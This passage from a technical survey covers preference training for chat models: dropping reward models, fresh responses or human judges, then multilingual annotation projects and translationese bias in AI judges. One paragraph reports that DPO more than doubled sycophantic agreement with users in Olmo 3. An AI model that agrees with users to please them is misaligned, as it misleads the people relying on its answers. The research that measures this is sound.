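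For a team that wants a usable chat model, the reward model is probably the easiest stage to omit. Djuhera and colleagues' results also support this, although they come from a different experiment. With Llama, the best and worst datasets for DPO differed by 3.8 points. However, RLOO, which does use a reward model, beat DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests. Bhaskar and colleagues compared DPO, PPO and GRPO in the same setting and got their best results with GRPO. Their version of DPO used pairs of responses generated by the policy, so it needed the reward model to decide which response was better. Without a reward model or some other judge, DPO is limited to comparisons that already exist.

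A team that uses a reward model needs a good one. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning stage for Llama with two other reward models. The chat average was 33.1 with Skywork-V2 but 8.8 with ArmoRM, an older and weaker model, which was barely above the 7.1 from SFT alone. The training prompts also matter. When the model reasoned before answering, training on real users' requests gave a chat average of 35.4, while training on a random sample of the Tülu 3 prompts, many of them mathematics problems or attempts to provoke harmful replies, gave 25.5.

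### Without fresh responses

Ordinary DPO trains offline, on a fixed set of responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared offline and online training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, and online training generally performed better. The offline policies became good at classifying which of two responses was better, but they generated worse responses than the online policies. Training offline on data from an online run did not close the gap, so better data coverage can't be the whole explanation.

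Online training can work without fresh human comparisons. Anthropic's test, which compared old data with an equal amount of mixed old and fresh data, is still among the cleanest evidence that fresh comparisons help. But the fresh data also came from better models, so the benefit may be due to quality as much as to freshness.

Offline training can be useful. For Olmo 3, DPO improved on SFT even though the preference pairs came from other companies' models. But more pairs don't always help. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, scores for chat and logic puzzles peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores for contest mathematics kept improving beyond that point. They therefore tune the size of the dataset and stop early.

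### Without human judges

Later in 2022, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaced crowdworkers' comparisons for harmlessness with a model's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, had a model criticize and revise its own harmful answers according to them, and ran SFT on the revised answers. A model then compared pairs of responses using the same principles. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones that were about as helpful. However, people still supplied about 135,000 comparisons for helpfulness, and the process began with a model already trained with RLHF.

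Google researchers compared the two kinds of feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI feedback to the SFT model 71% of the time, and the one trained on human feedback 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with 88% of responses rated harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback. Overall, the results are close to a draw on three fairly narrow tasks. However, the AI judge may have picked up human preferences in its own training, in which case the procedure still relies on people indirectly.

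In today's open recipes, the preference stage often has no human judges. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 used about 260,000 preference pairs. For 125,000 of them, the developers took answers from a larger and a smaller Qwen model and counted the larger model's answer as better without having anyone judge them, an approach called delta learning. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. The remaining 10,000 were longer conversations.

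Ettinger and colleagues saw no improvement when they updated an older pipeline with a newer GPT judge and newer models to write the responses. The average score on nine benchmarks was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old data and 51.9 for SFT alone. They suspected that all the responses were now too good for the pairs to contain much contrast. Making sure that weak models contributed, and always using the worst response as the rejected one, raised the average to 57.4. Delta learning pairs alone reached 57.6, and combining them with the GPT-judged pairs reached 60.4.

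This result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of rejected responses hardly matters. Both could be true if a worse rejected response helps mainly when the two responses in a pair would otherwise be almost equally good, but neither experiment establishes whether that is the case.

Removing human annotators did not eliminate sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and later reinforcement learning did not undo the increase. Delta learning alone led to a higher rate than GPT-4.1's judgements alone. Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to annotators who reward agreement, but no human annotator had compared these responses, so preference training can evidently cause sycophancy in other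 ways too.

None of this shows that human comparisons are worse than a model's. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, HelpSteer, which uses people's ratings, added less than half a point, while UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4's ratings, added 1.3 and 1.8. But HelpSteer is small, and 35% of its prompts were of average quality or worse. A fair test would have people and a model judge the same responses to the same prompts, at today's level of quality.

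### What each stage adds in a current recipe

Olmo 3 is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, mostly with verifiable rewards. Ettinger and colleagues publish scores after each stage, so the gains are easy to follow. This table gives the scores for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, a version that answers without reasoning first.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
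|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests, judged by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO gave by far the largest gain in chat, but chat performance lost more than a third of that gain in the next stage. The same happened with the 32-billion-parameter Think version, which reasons before it answers. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning. When the developers extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model improved a great deal at contest mathematics and at following precise instructions, but its AlpacaEval score fell to 69.1,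 the same as after SFT.

A later stage might make up for a missing one, so scores after each stage don't show the effect of leaving one out. Ettinger and colleagues tested this effect with the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average on ten benchmarks was 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 with DPO added, 71.9 with reinforcement learning added and 74.1 with both. Leaving out DPO therefore lowered the average by 2.2 points, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowered it by 1.4. These results come from single runs, and about a third of the loss without DPO comes from one science test, GPQA, which is the noisiest in the suite. None of the ten benchmarks measures open-ended chat, where DPO matters most. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO stayed ahead of the one without it throughout reinforcement learning.

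The benefit of a stage may also appear only after a later one. Limiting the length of preferred answers during DPO lowered the Instruct model's mathematics scores at first, but after reinforcement learning the model scored higher than a version trained without the limit. The last stage also relies partly on preference-style judging, because another language model scores the answers for general chat. Training only on precise instructions that a program could check lowered AlpacaEval scores, and mixing in the judged chat prompts prevented this drop.

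By these results, Bai and colleagues were right that a chat model can do without a separate stage of written demonstrations, though the best ones use it. The three steps they called essential have turned out to be replaceable, at different costs:

| Left out | Evidence that this can work | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Reinforcement learning alone matched two companies' own chat models on chat (Bhaskar and colleagues) | 22.3 chat points for Llama, 7.5 for Qwen; readable reasoning in R1-Zero |
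| Comparisons | LIMA, with 1,000 examples, tied with or beat an RLHF model in 65% of cases | Annotators preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline 73.4% of the time (Ouyang and colleagues) |
| Separate reward model | DPO came within 2.5% of PPO on the same data | A little quality, mostly in mathematics, and a way to score new responses |
| Fresh responses | DPO on other models' answers improved Olmo 3 (Ettinger and colleagues) | Better writing at the same KL divergence |
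| Human judges | AI feedback nearly matched human feedback on summaries and helpfulness | Direct evidence of what people prefer; sycophancy can still increase |
| Reinforcement learning after DPO | Olmo 3 7B Think lost only 1.4 points on average | Most of the gain in contest mathematics for the 32B Instruct model |

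## Collecting preference data from speakers of other languages

The mathematics is the same in every language, whichever of these stages a team keeps, because the Bradley–Terry loss, PPO and DPO work on scores and token probabilities. The data, however, depends on the language. To get judgements of a bear story in Icelandic, a team needs people who read Icelandic well, requests that Icelanders would really make, and a model whose Icelandic is worth reading.

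Few teams have released preference data collected from speakers of other languages. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) name only two notable multilingual datasets that use neither translation from English nor an AI judge: OpenAssistant and HelpSteer3-Preference. They then add their own.

### What has to be redone

Prompts about culture are hard to get, even from native speakers. Guo and colleagues went through Aya, a large collection of questions and answers written by people in 65 languages, and kept only the questions about culture. That left 1,324 of 4,909 in Chinese, 600 of 3,264 in Japanese and 457 of 14,210 in Arabic. Many of the others could be asked anywhere, such as how many hearts an octopus has.

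To fill gaps in their data, researchers asked Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers who had lived abroad to search social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and write questions from what they found. One question was whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers do. Locals seldom write such things down. Google gave better answers in English to questions about everyday habits and manners, but better answers in the local language to questions about proverbs, opinions and local names.

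Real users' prompts may instead be too easy. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the non-English prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared before April 2023. They suspect that these prompts are fairly easy, because models were weak in other languages at the time and people may have adjusted their requests. A team that reuses old prompts may therefore miss the harder requests that people had learned not to make.

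The responses must be good enough for a choice between them to be informative. Anthropic's red-teaming data had already shown the problem with choosing between two bad responses, and in a language with little training text, both may be bad by default. *Government of Iceland*, OpenAI's account of a project with Icelandic volunteers, reports that GPT-4 wrote Icelandic with grammatical errors, wrong cultural facts and "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translated text. The volunteers therefore chose the best response and also edited it. For *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) had people write the responses. Other teams collect responses from several existing models. NVIDIA used 17, and Guo and colleagues used nine.

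Annotation guidelines for other languages need some rules that English projects don't. A model trained mostly on English may answer in the wrong language, as InstructGPT often did, or switch between two languages. Wang and colleagues told their multilingual annotators to penalize a response in an unexpected language. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) treated grammatical errors and unexpected mixing of Chinese and English as failures of helpfulness. In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) had Indonesian annotators score fluency separately from relevance, so that a well-phrased answer to the wrong question would still get a low score for relevance.

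NVIDIA hired annotators for its general, science and coding tasks through Scale AI, but hired its multilingual annotators through another company, Translated, and required them to be fluent in the target language. Annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, so they probably needed decent English too. Requiring English makes the justifications easy for an English-speaking team to check, but it excludes people who speak only the target language, who may have the most to gain from a better model.

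Checking the data is difficult if nobody on the team reads the language. Anthropic's researchers could pick their best workers by reading samples of the workers' conversations. A team that can't read the language needs more speakers to check the work of the first ones. Guo and colleagues recruited nine people who had not helped to build the dataset, and each re-rated the responses to 75 random questions. Software can do only some of the checking. Kilcher and colleagues had messages in 35 languages but could run their automatic toxicity detector on only five of them: English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian.

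| Project | Languages | Who judged | Size | Training with the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (Kilcher and colleagues) | 35, mostly English and Spanish | Over 13,500 volunteers, who also wrote the messages | 161,443 messages | SFT, reward models, reinforcement learning |
| ChatGLM-RLHF (Hou and colleagues) | Mainly Chinese | Annotators with guidelines on helpfulness, safety and fluency | 221,866 comparisons | Reward model, PPO and DPO |
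| IndoPref (Wiyono and colleagues) | Indonesian | Two groups of native speakers | 522 prompts, 4,099 pairs | None; a test for AI judges and reward models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part (Wang and colleagues) | 13 | Three to five fluent speakers per item | 8,063 comparisons | Reward models, RLOO |
| CARE (Guo and colleagues) | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | Nine native speakers, and nine more for checks | 3,490 questions, about 31,700 responses | Mainly DPO |
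| GPT-4 in Icelandic (OpenAI) | Icelandic | 40 volunteers | Not stated | "RLHF", with edited answers |

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant set out in 2023 to give researchers an open alternative to the private data of companies like OpenAI. Volunteers on a website did one small task at a time. They could write an opening prompt, reply as the user or the assistant, label a message for quality and rule-breaking, or rank several replies. Each prompt grew into a tree, with alternative replies branching off at every step.

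The volunteers weren't paid, so the organizers had to steer them in other ways. Writing prompts was so popular that the organizers held a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Writing an assistant's reply took longer and sometimes required research, so it earned more points on a public leaderboard. Replies that other volunteers ranked highly earned extra points. The moderators had a separate leaderboard, the "Trollboard", which listed the users who had received the most complaints and negative labels.

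The method attracted many people but left most conversations unfinished. Of 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 consisted of a single prompt waiting in the lottery, and 10,968 were complete. A few very active users wrote a large share of the messages. Among 270 people who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26.

The mix of languages in the project's data followed publicity rather than numbers of speakers. English was common because the project began among English-speaking programmers, and Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-language machine learning had promoted it. English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian account for more than 83% of the messages, and the other 30 languages make up the rest. A volunteer project that accepts every language therefore still needs people to recruit speakers of each one.

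Kilcher and colleagues trained several models on the data. The cleanest comparison of SFT with RLHF uses a 30-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Test | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven language-understanding tests | 68.03 | 68.51 |
| Vicuna Elo (chat) | 979 | 1068 |
| OpenAI Evals | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.20 | 0.15 |

RLHF clearly helped in chat, giving a lead of 89 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of the time. It made almost no difference on two of the other tests and lowered the programming score. These results are much weaker than those OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT.

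Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the rankings are the problem. OpenAI's annotators ranked responses from the SFT model, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers. A reward model trained on those replies is exposed to many human mistakes but few of the mistakes a chat model makes, even though it is used to score the chat model's responses during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the working assumption, described by Lambert, that comparisons work best on the model's own responses, but OpenAssistant had not tested it by the time of publication. The tests are also mostly in English, so they provide little evidence of how the data affected performance in the other 34 languages.

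### A full repetition in Chinese

The work on ChatGLM, a chat assistant from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, is the closest equivalent to InstructGPT in a language other than English. Hou and colleagues kept all three of InstructGPT's stages and also tried DPO. Their 221,866 comparisons are far fewer than Meta's 1.4 million but more than Anthropic's.

The researchers sorted prompts by purpose so that each kind had enough examples, then used a classifier to drop unclear or unanswerable ones. For example, it would keep a request for a three-day trip to Beijing on a budget of 5,000 but drop a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers. Annotators then chose between two responses, and the researchers removed ties and cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent.

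The Chinese annotators liked long, well-structured answers, much as English-speaking ones do. Hou and colleagues therefore grouped pairs by the difference in length between the two responses and balanced each group so that the longer response won as often as the shorter one. Within a group, length alone then no longer predicts the winner. Their larger reward model matched people's choices on 65% of test pairs, about the same as Meta's.

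They changed PPO as well, because their reward model's scores varied widely from task to task. Hou and colleagues therefore generated one reference response to each prompt in advance and trained on

(score of the new response) − (score of the reference response) − KL penalty.

If the model's poems typically score 3 and its solutions to sums typically score −1, both scores now start near zero, and the policy earns a reward only for doing better than before on the same prompt.

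Like OpenAI, ChatGLM's developers found that reinforcement learning damaged some of their model's existing skills. After SFT, the model identified itself as ChatGLM, but after reinforcement learning it identified itself as "an AI assistant" and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that other software has to read. To remedy this, the developers mixed a few human-written examples of such tasks into the training.

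In the main test, two human evaluators compared the 32-billion-parameter model's responses before and after PPO on each of 400 Chinese instructions. They preferred the PPO model in 30% of cases and the SFT model in 15%, and called the rest ties. The rules made it easy to declare a tie, so a win should mean a clear advantage. In creative writing, PPO won 40% to 8%. In mathematics it won 16% to 14%, but that difference is too small to be meaningful with only 50 questions.

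GPT-4's ratings of answers to AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended questions in Chinese, show the same pattern, rising from 6.37 out of 10 for SFT to 6.68 with DPO and 6.75 with PPO. But GPT-4 tends to favor longer responses, and the PPO model's were about a quarter longer than the SFT model's and the DPO model's about a third longer. In the category for advanced Chinese, PPO raised the large model's score from 6.62 to 6.97 but slightly lowered the small model's, and DPO lowered both. Learning what Chinese speakers prefer evidently did not guarantee a better grasp of Chinese.

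The 2022 procedure therefore works in Chinese for a model already trained on a large amount of Chinese text. Hou and colleagues did not test how much of the gain they could have gotten from English comparisons, which a team with a smaller budget would most like to know. In 2023, researchers at Fudan University released MOSS-RLHF, which includes reward models for Chinese and English along with their PPO code, so that other teams could start without collecting comparisons first.

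### Indonesian, and NVIDIA's 13 languages

IndoPref is a preference dataset for Indonesian, which over 200 million people speak. When Wiyono and colleagues began it, they knew of no preference data that Indonesians had written and judged themselves. Native speakers wrote or adapted 522 prompts on subjects including logic, programming, creative writing and safety. Five chat models answered each prompt. Two groups of annotators scored every response for relevance and fluency on a five-point scale and picked a favorite.

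Five responses give ten possible pairs, or 5,220 for the whole set, and the published dataset has 4,099. The two groups' scores agreed very closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. These figures aren't comparable with the roughly 73% agreement among OpenAI's annotators, because alpha measures agreement across a whole rating scale and penalizes small differences less than large ones. Wiyono and colleagues also warn that they had few annotators, from a fairly narrow part of Indonesian society, which tends to make agreement easier.

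The IndoPref study used its preference pairs to test AI judges and reward models, not to train a chat model. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the same response as the annotators 74.3% of the time. Judging translations was the hardest task, with no model above 61%. With about 4,000 pairs from 522 prompts, IndoPref is better suited to checking a model than to training one from scratch.

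HelpSteer3-Preference is much larger, with 40,476 comparisons, but only 8,063 of them belong to the multilingual part. Chinese makes up 30.2% of that part, or about 2,400 comparisons. Korean, French and Spanish have around 800 each. Polish and Indonesian have fewer than 180 each, which is less than one person could judge in a week. The multilingual part contains no Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, nor any other language native to Africa or South Asia.

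Annotators compared two responses on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, with no neutral option. They could also mark both as invalid. To control quality, the researchers kept the three judgements closest together and discarded the item if even those differed by more than two points. They report agreement of 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.9 for the English parts, on a measure that gives large disagreements more weight. The filtering raised all these figures, because removing outliers increases agreement among the remaining judgements.

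The multilingual annotators expressed weak preferences far more often than the English ones. That could reflect the easier prompts, or Scale AI may have trained its annotators to express stronger preferences. A buyer who uses different vendors for different languages can't easily separate the effect of the vendor from that of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the multilingual part of the data and another on the English parts. The multilingual model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, an English benchmark, against 79.9% for the English model, mainly because long answers misled it less. When both answers were short, each model picked the right one about 85% of the time. When only the wrong answer was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model and 78.3% for the multilingual model.

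The order reversed when the researchers used the reward models to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with RLOO. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Each run also used the prompts from its own reward model's data, so the difference isn't due to the reward models alone. More importantly, the researchers hired Korean and Polish speakers to improve responses for users of those languages, but the chat tests are overwhelmingly in English and can't measure whether those users would notice an improvement.

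### What native judgements add to translated data

CARE comes closest to measuring this. Its annotators read nine models' answers to each question, ranked them by cultural appropriateness and scored each from 1 to 10. Guo and colleagues paired the highest-scoring answer to each question with the lowest and used DPO to train four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs. They did the same with translated versions of two English datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca, and with the Chinese and Japanese comparisons from HelpSteer3. They tested the models on 150 new questions about each culture, asked in that culture's language. GPT-4o scored the answers against a human reference, and its scores closely matched those of native annotators.

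The table gives averages over the four models. For translated data, it uses the better of the two sets for each model. Only OpenOrca was available in Japanese.

| Language | Before training | Translated, general | HelpSteer3: native judges, general | CARE: native judges, cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.84 | 4.19 | – | 4.29 |
| Chinese | 5.27 | 5.39 | 5.03 | 5.75 |
| Japanese | 3.46 | 3.25 | 3.42 | 3.68 |

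CARE outperformed the better of the two translated sets in 11 of 12 cases, by 0.3 points on average, with less data. In Japanese, it used 757 questions, compared with 12,900 translated pairs, and the translated pairs made the models worse. In Arabic, though, translated data brought most of the improvement, and CARE added only 0.1 points.

Native judges can't be credited with the whole difference, because CARE's training and test questions are both about culture, while the translated sets are general and come with AI judgements. HelpSteer3 is a useful control because fluent speakers judged it but its topics are general. In Chinese, it lowered the scores of three of the four models and did worse on average than translated data. This suggests that much of CARE's advantage comes from the topics of its questions. Isolating the value of native judgement would require having native speakers and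 an AI each judge the same answers to the same questions, then training separately on each set of judgements.

Besides CARE's own test, the models trained on CARE improved in most cases on two other benchmarks of local knowledge, BLEnD and INCLUDE, except on the Arabic part of INCLUDE.

Preference data did little for models that were weak in Japanese. Mistral 7B scored 2.34 on the Japanese questions before training on CARE's comparisons and 2.35 after, while Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.63 to 3.11. Swallow, a version of the same Llama model that Japanese researchers had trained further on Japanese text and instructions, scored 5.69 without the comparisons and 6.01 with them. The additional Japanese training added about three points, and the native speakers' judgements added about a third of a point more. A team whose base model is weak in the target language should probably spend money on text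 in that language first.

### GPT-4 and the Icelandic volunteers

Iceland has fewer than 400,000 people. Because most of them also speak English, they may stop using Icelandic with computers if computers work well only in English. In May 2022 the country's president led a delegation to American technology companies, and the visit resulted in a partnership between OpenAI and Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company.

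On the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) reported that 40 volunteers had been training the model with Miðeind "for the past few weeks". It also called Icelandic the first language other than English to feature in GPT-4's development phase. According to OpenAI, a volunteer entered a prompt, chose the best of GPT-4's four answers and edited it into an ideal answer, which OpenAI then used for further training.

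Choosing one answer out of four gives three comparisons, and the edited text is a demonstration of the kind used in SFT. The sources differ somewhat on which kind of data mattered. OpenAI calls the process RLHF. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), which Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs wrote with Miðeind, also uses that term but describes training on "ideal Icelandic prompts and completions", which sounds more like imitation. Neither source mentions a reward model for Icelandic.

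It is hard to say how well this worked, because neither organization gives scores from before and after the volunteers' round. OpenAI says that RLHF "produces results with just 100 examples", and contrasts this with Miðeind's earlier, disappointing attempt to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples. But GPT-4 was a far better model than GPT-3, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the method made the difference. OpenAI gives one example of an answer that needed correcting, to a question about whether Icelandic babies nap outdoors in their prams. GPT-4 correctly answered that they do, but its Icelandic contained several mistakes. OpenAI wrote that the model still had room for improvement after one round.

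GPT models did get better at Icelandic afterwards, and the ministry reports that Miðeind's benchmarks showed gradual improvement with each update. But by then Iceland had made more than four billion words of good Icelandic text available to OpenAI, which used it for GPT-4 Turbo and later models. GPT-4o also had a larger and more multilingual token vocabulary, so it split words from smaller languages into fewer pieces. Either change could explain the improvement even if the volunteers' work had no effect.

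The ministry says the first round was meant only to estimate how much effort a small language would need. It did show that a country can find 40 willing people in a few weeks. But no one has published the test behind the claim about 100 examples, so that claim isn't yet a reliable basis for a language community's plans.

### What native annotation costs

If each comparison takes five minutes, including the time to read both responses and look up a fact or two, 10,000 comparisons take 833 hours with one annotator per item, or 2,500 hours with three. At $18 an hour, which Guo and colleagues paid their Chinese and Arabic annotators, the wages come to $15,000 or $45,000. Each judgement costs $1.50, in line with Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more.

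The actual cost is higher because it also includes writing prompts, training annotators, checking their work and perhaps paying a vendor's margin. Wages also vary a great deal between countries. At the same hourly wage and speed, with one judgement per pair, ChatGLM's 221,866 comparisons would have taken about 18,500 hours and cost about $333,000.

For a small language, recruiting annotators may be harder than funding them. A group of 40, like Iceland's, would have to work about 62 hours each to complete the 2,500 hours, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Two full-time annotators, the number who built the Arabic part of CARE, would need more than seven months.

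In 2,500 hours the team can collect 30,000 judgements, either one for each of 30,000 prompts or three for each of 10,000. Under the simple model used earlier for OpenAI's annotators, if each annotator is right 84% of the time, single judgements of 30,000 pairs give about 25,200 correct labels and 4,800 wrong ones. A majority of three is right about 93% of the time, so 10,000 pairs give about 9,300 correct labels and 700 wrong ones.

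For training a reward model, it is usually better to collect judgments on many prompts than to collect more judgments on each of fewer prompts. Much of the random error in the judgments cancels out, but the model gets no training on subjects that the prompts don't cover. More prompts can also bring in more dialects, age groups and everyday situations, if the people writing them are varied.

Having several annotators judge the same item is more useful in a test set than in training data, because a wrong test label directly lowers a good model's score. Repeated judgements also show which questions people disagree on and which annotators are careless. But if all the annotators learned the same outdated grammar rule at school, the majority label will follow that rule.

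A team could also use the same 30,000 judgements to cover 27,000 training pairs once and 1,000 test pairs three times. Similarly, Guo and colleagues had a small sample rated again, and Hou and colleagues assigned two evaluators to each test instruction. NVIDIA paid for three to five judgements of every item. If prompts are scarce, the team can show more responses to each one, as IndoPref did with five responses per prompt, but annotators then spend longer reading and the resulting pairs share responses.

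## Using translation and AI judges instead of native speakers

A team that can't find or afford enough native speakers can reuse English preference data. Suppose it wants data in Icelandic and has an English comparison in which an annotator preferred a charming bear story to a dry one. It could translate the request and both stories and keep the annotator's choice. Or it could translate only the request and have a model write new stories in Icelandic. Those stories would then need a judge, and the cheapest options are a chat model or an existing reward model.

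| Substitute | Borrowed from English | What is left of people's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Translated comparisons | Prompt, responses and choice | A choice between the English originals, if a person made it |
| Translated prompts with new responses | Prompt | Nothing, until the new responses get a judgement |
| Reward model as judge | Usually most of its training comparisons | Choices between other responses, mostly in English |
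| Chat model as judge | Much of its training | Whatever the model picked up about people's preferences |

Translated comparisons stay closest to a real human choice, but the reason for the choice must still apply after translation. A story that leaves out the seal will still leave it out in Icelandic. But if the annotator chose a story for its pun, the translation may lose the pun and still be labeled the better story. Both stories also have a translator's wording, so the pair can't teach a model to write natural Icelandic. According to Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO promotes features that are more common in preferred responses than in rejected ones, and translationese is equally common in both.

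Like the developers of Rufus-Air, the developers of several multilingual models used the term RLHF without collecting any new human judgements.

### Okapi, step by step

Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Okapi*, took the three stages of InstructGPT to 26 languages, from German and Chinese to Nepali and Kannada. They repeated the following steps for each language:

1. They started with 158,000 English instructions and answers. Of these, 52,000 came from Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model had generated, and the researchers generated the other 106,000 in the same way.
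2. ChatGPT translated the instructions and answers into the target language.
3. The base model went through SFT on the 52,000 translated Alpaca examples.
4. The resulting model wrote four responses to each of 42,000 other instructions.
5. ChatGPT translated each instruction and its four responses back into English, then ranked the translations from best to worst, without ties.
6. A reward model learned from these rankings, and PPO trained the SFT model against it on the remaining 64,000 instructions.

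People contributed mainly 205 English seed instructions to the training data, which served as examples for generating the rest. The researchers relied heavily on translation because they expected ChatGPT to answer and judge better in English. This way, it only had to translate in the other languages.

Translating the responses back into English can hide their flaws, because ChatGPT can turn a clumsy Kannada sentence into smooth English. ChatGPT was supposed to rank the responses for correctness, coherence and naturalness. The original responses were still in the conversation when it ranked them, but the prompt was about the translations. A response full of grammatical errors could therefore rank first.

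Lai and colleagues compared the results with SFT on all 158,000 examples, so both methods used the same instructions. The table gives average accuracy for two base models with 7 billion parameters, BLOOM (averaged over all 26 languages) and LLaMA (averaged over 14).

| Test | BLOOM | + SFT | + SFT and PPO | LLaMA | + SFT | + SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 28.2 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 37.3 |
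| HellaSwag (sensible continuations) | 36.8 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| MMLU (general and professional knowledge) | 27.1 | 26.6 | 26.9 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 30.8 |

The full procedure beat SFT on every average, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. But guessing scores about 25% on these tests, and many results are close to that. In the seven languages with the least text on the web, BLOOM averaged 25.1% on ARC before any training and 25.6% after PPO, so ARC can hardly show whether the procedure worked in those languages. ChatGPT translated the tests from English, and all of them are multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether a Nepali speaker would like the model's answers.

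A year later, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) reported in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that multilingual models without preference training outperformed Okapi's. One of these was Aya 23 8B, a chat model for 23 languages from the Canadian company Cohere. Dang and colleagues suspect that translation had left artifacts in Okapi's data. They may be right, but Aya 23 was also a newer model with different training, and the preference stage produced a small gain in Okapi's own tests. The comparison therefore shows that a better starting model can matter more than this kind of preference training, but not that translated data did harm.

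### Translations as the bad example

Dang and colleagues built a preference dataset so that translationese would mostly appear in the rejected responses. They took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages of Aya 23.

Two models then answered each prompt. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered in the language of the prompt. Command, an older model that was mainly good at English, answered in English, and the researchers machine-translated its answer. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time. A policy trained on these pairs should learn to avoid text that sounds translated, which it can't learn from pairs in which both answers are translations. The training improved Aya 23 8B, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

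A model could also match 91% of the labels just by detecting translations, without considering whether either answer was correct. OpenAI's reward model matched only about 72% of its annotators' choices, which depended on what the responses said.

The translated answers also came from the weaker model, so we can't conclude that Cohere's reward model scores answers lower because they are translated. The English pairs could serve as a control, since neither answer in them is a translation. If Command R+ won about 91% of those too, translation would have made little difference. A better test would use only Command R+ and compare its direct answers in a language such as Turkish with translations of its English answers.

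Dang and colleagues checked their reward model against GPT-4 Turbo, using responses from the same two Cohere models. The two judges agreed 87.3% of the time on average across the 23 languages, compared with about 73% among OpenAI's annotators. Much of this agreement could simply reflect that both judges usually favored the stronger model, Command R+. If each judge independently picked it 91% of the time, they would agree on about 84% of pairs by chance (0.91² + 0.09²), though the check used other prompts, on which the rate may have been different.

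### Do AI judges dislike translationese?

Later work suggests that AI judges tend to favor machine-translated text. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. One text in each pair was written by a person, and the other was the same text machine-translated into another language and back. The researchers showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders and counted only the cases in which it chose the same text both times. It showed little bias in languages with plenty of training data, but a much stronger preference for the machine-translated version in languages with little.

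Two properties of the text could explain this. The machine version won more often when its representation inside the model was closer to that of English text, and when the model could predict it more easily from an English translation. These are correlations, but they make sense for a judge trained mostly on English.

One weakness is that in most of the languages tested, the "human" text is a person's translation from English. The texts come from Belebele, a reading comprehension test with the same passages in 122 languages. The experiment shows that the judge prefers machine translation to human translation, but it may not measure how the judge would treat text originally written in those languages.

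*A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) reports a similar result for Swedish. It compares the probabilities that language models assign to human and machine translations of the same sentence. All the models favoured the machine version in most settings. In one setting without the English source, the largest model, Gemma-12B-it, chose the human version most often, but only 58% of the time.

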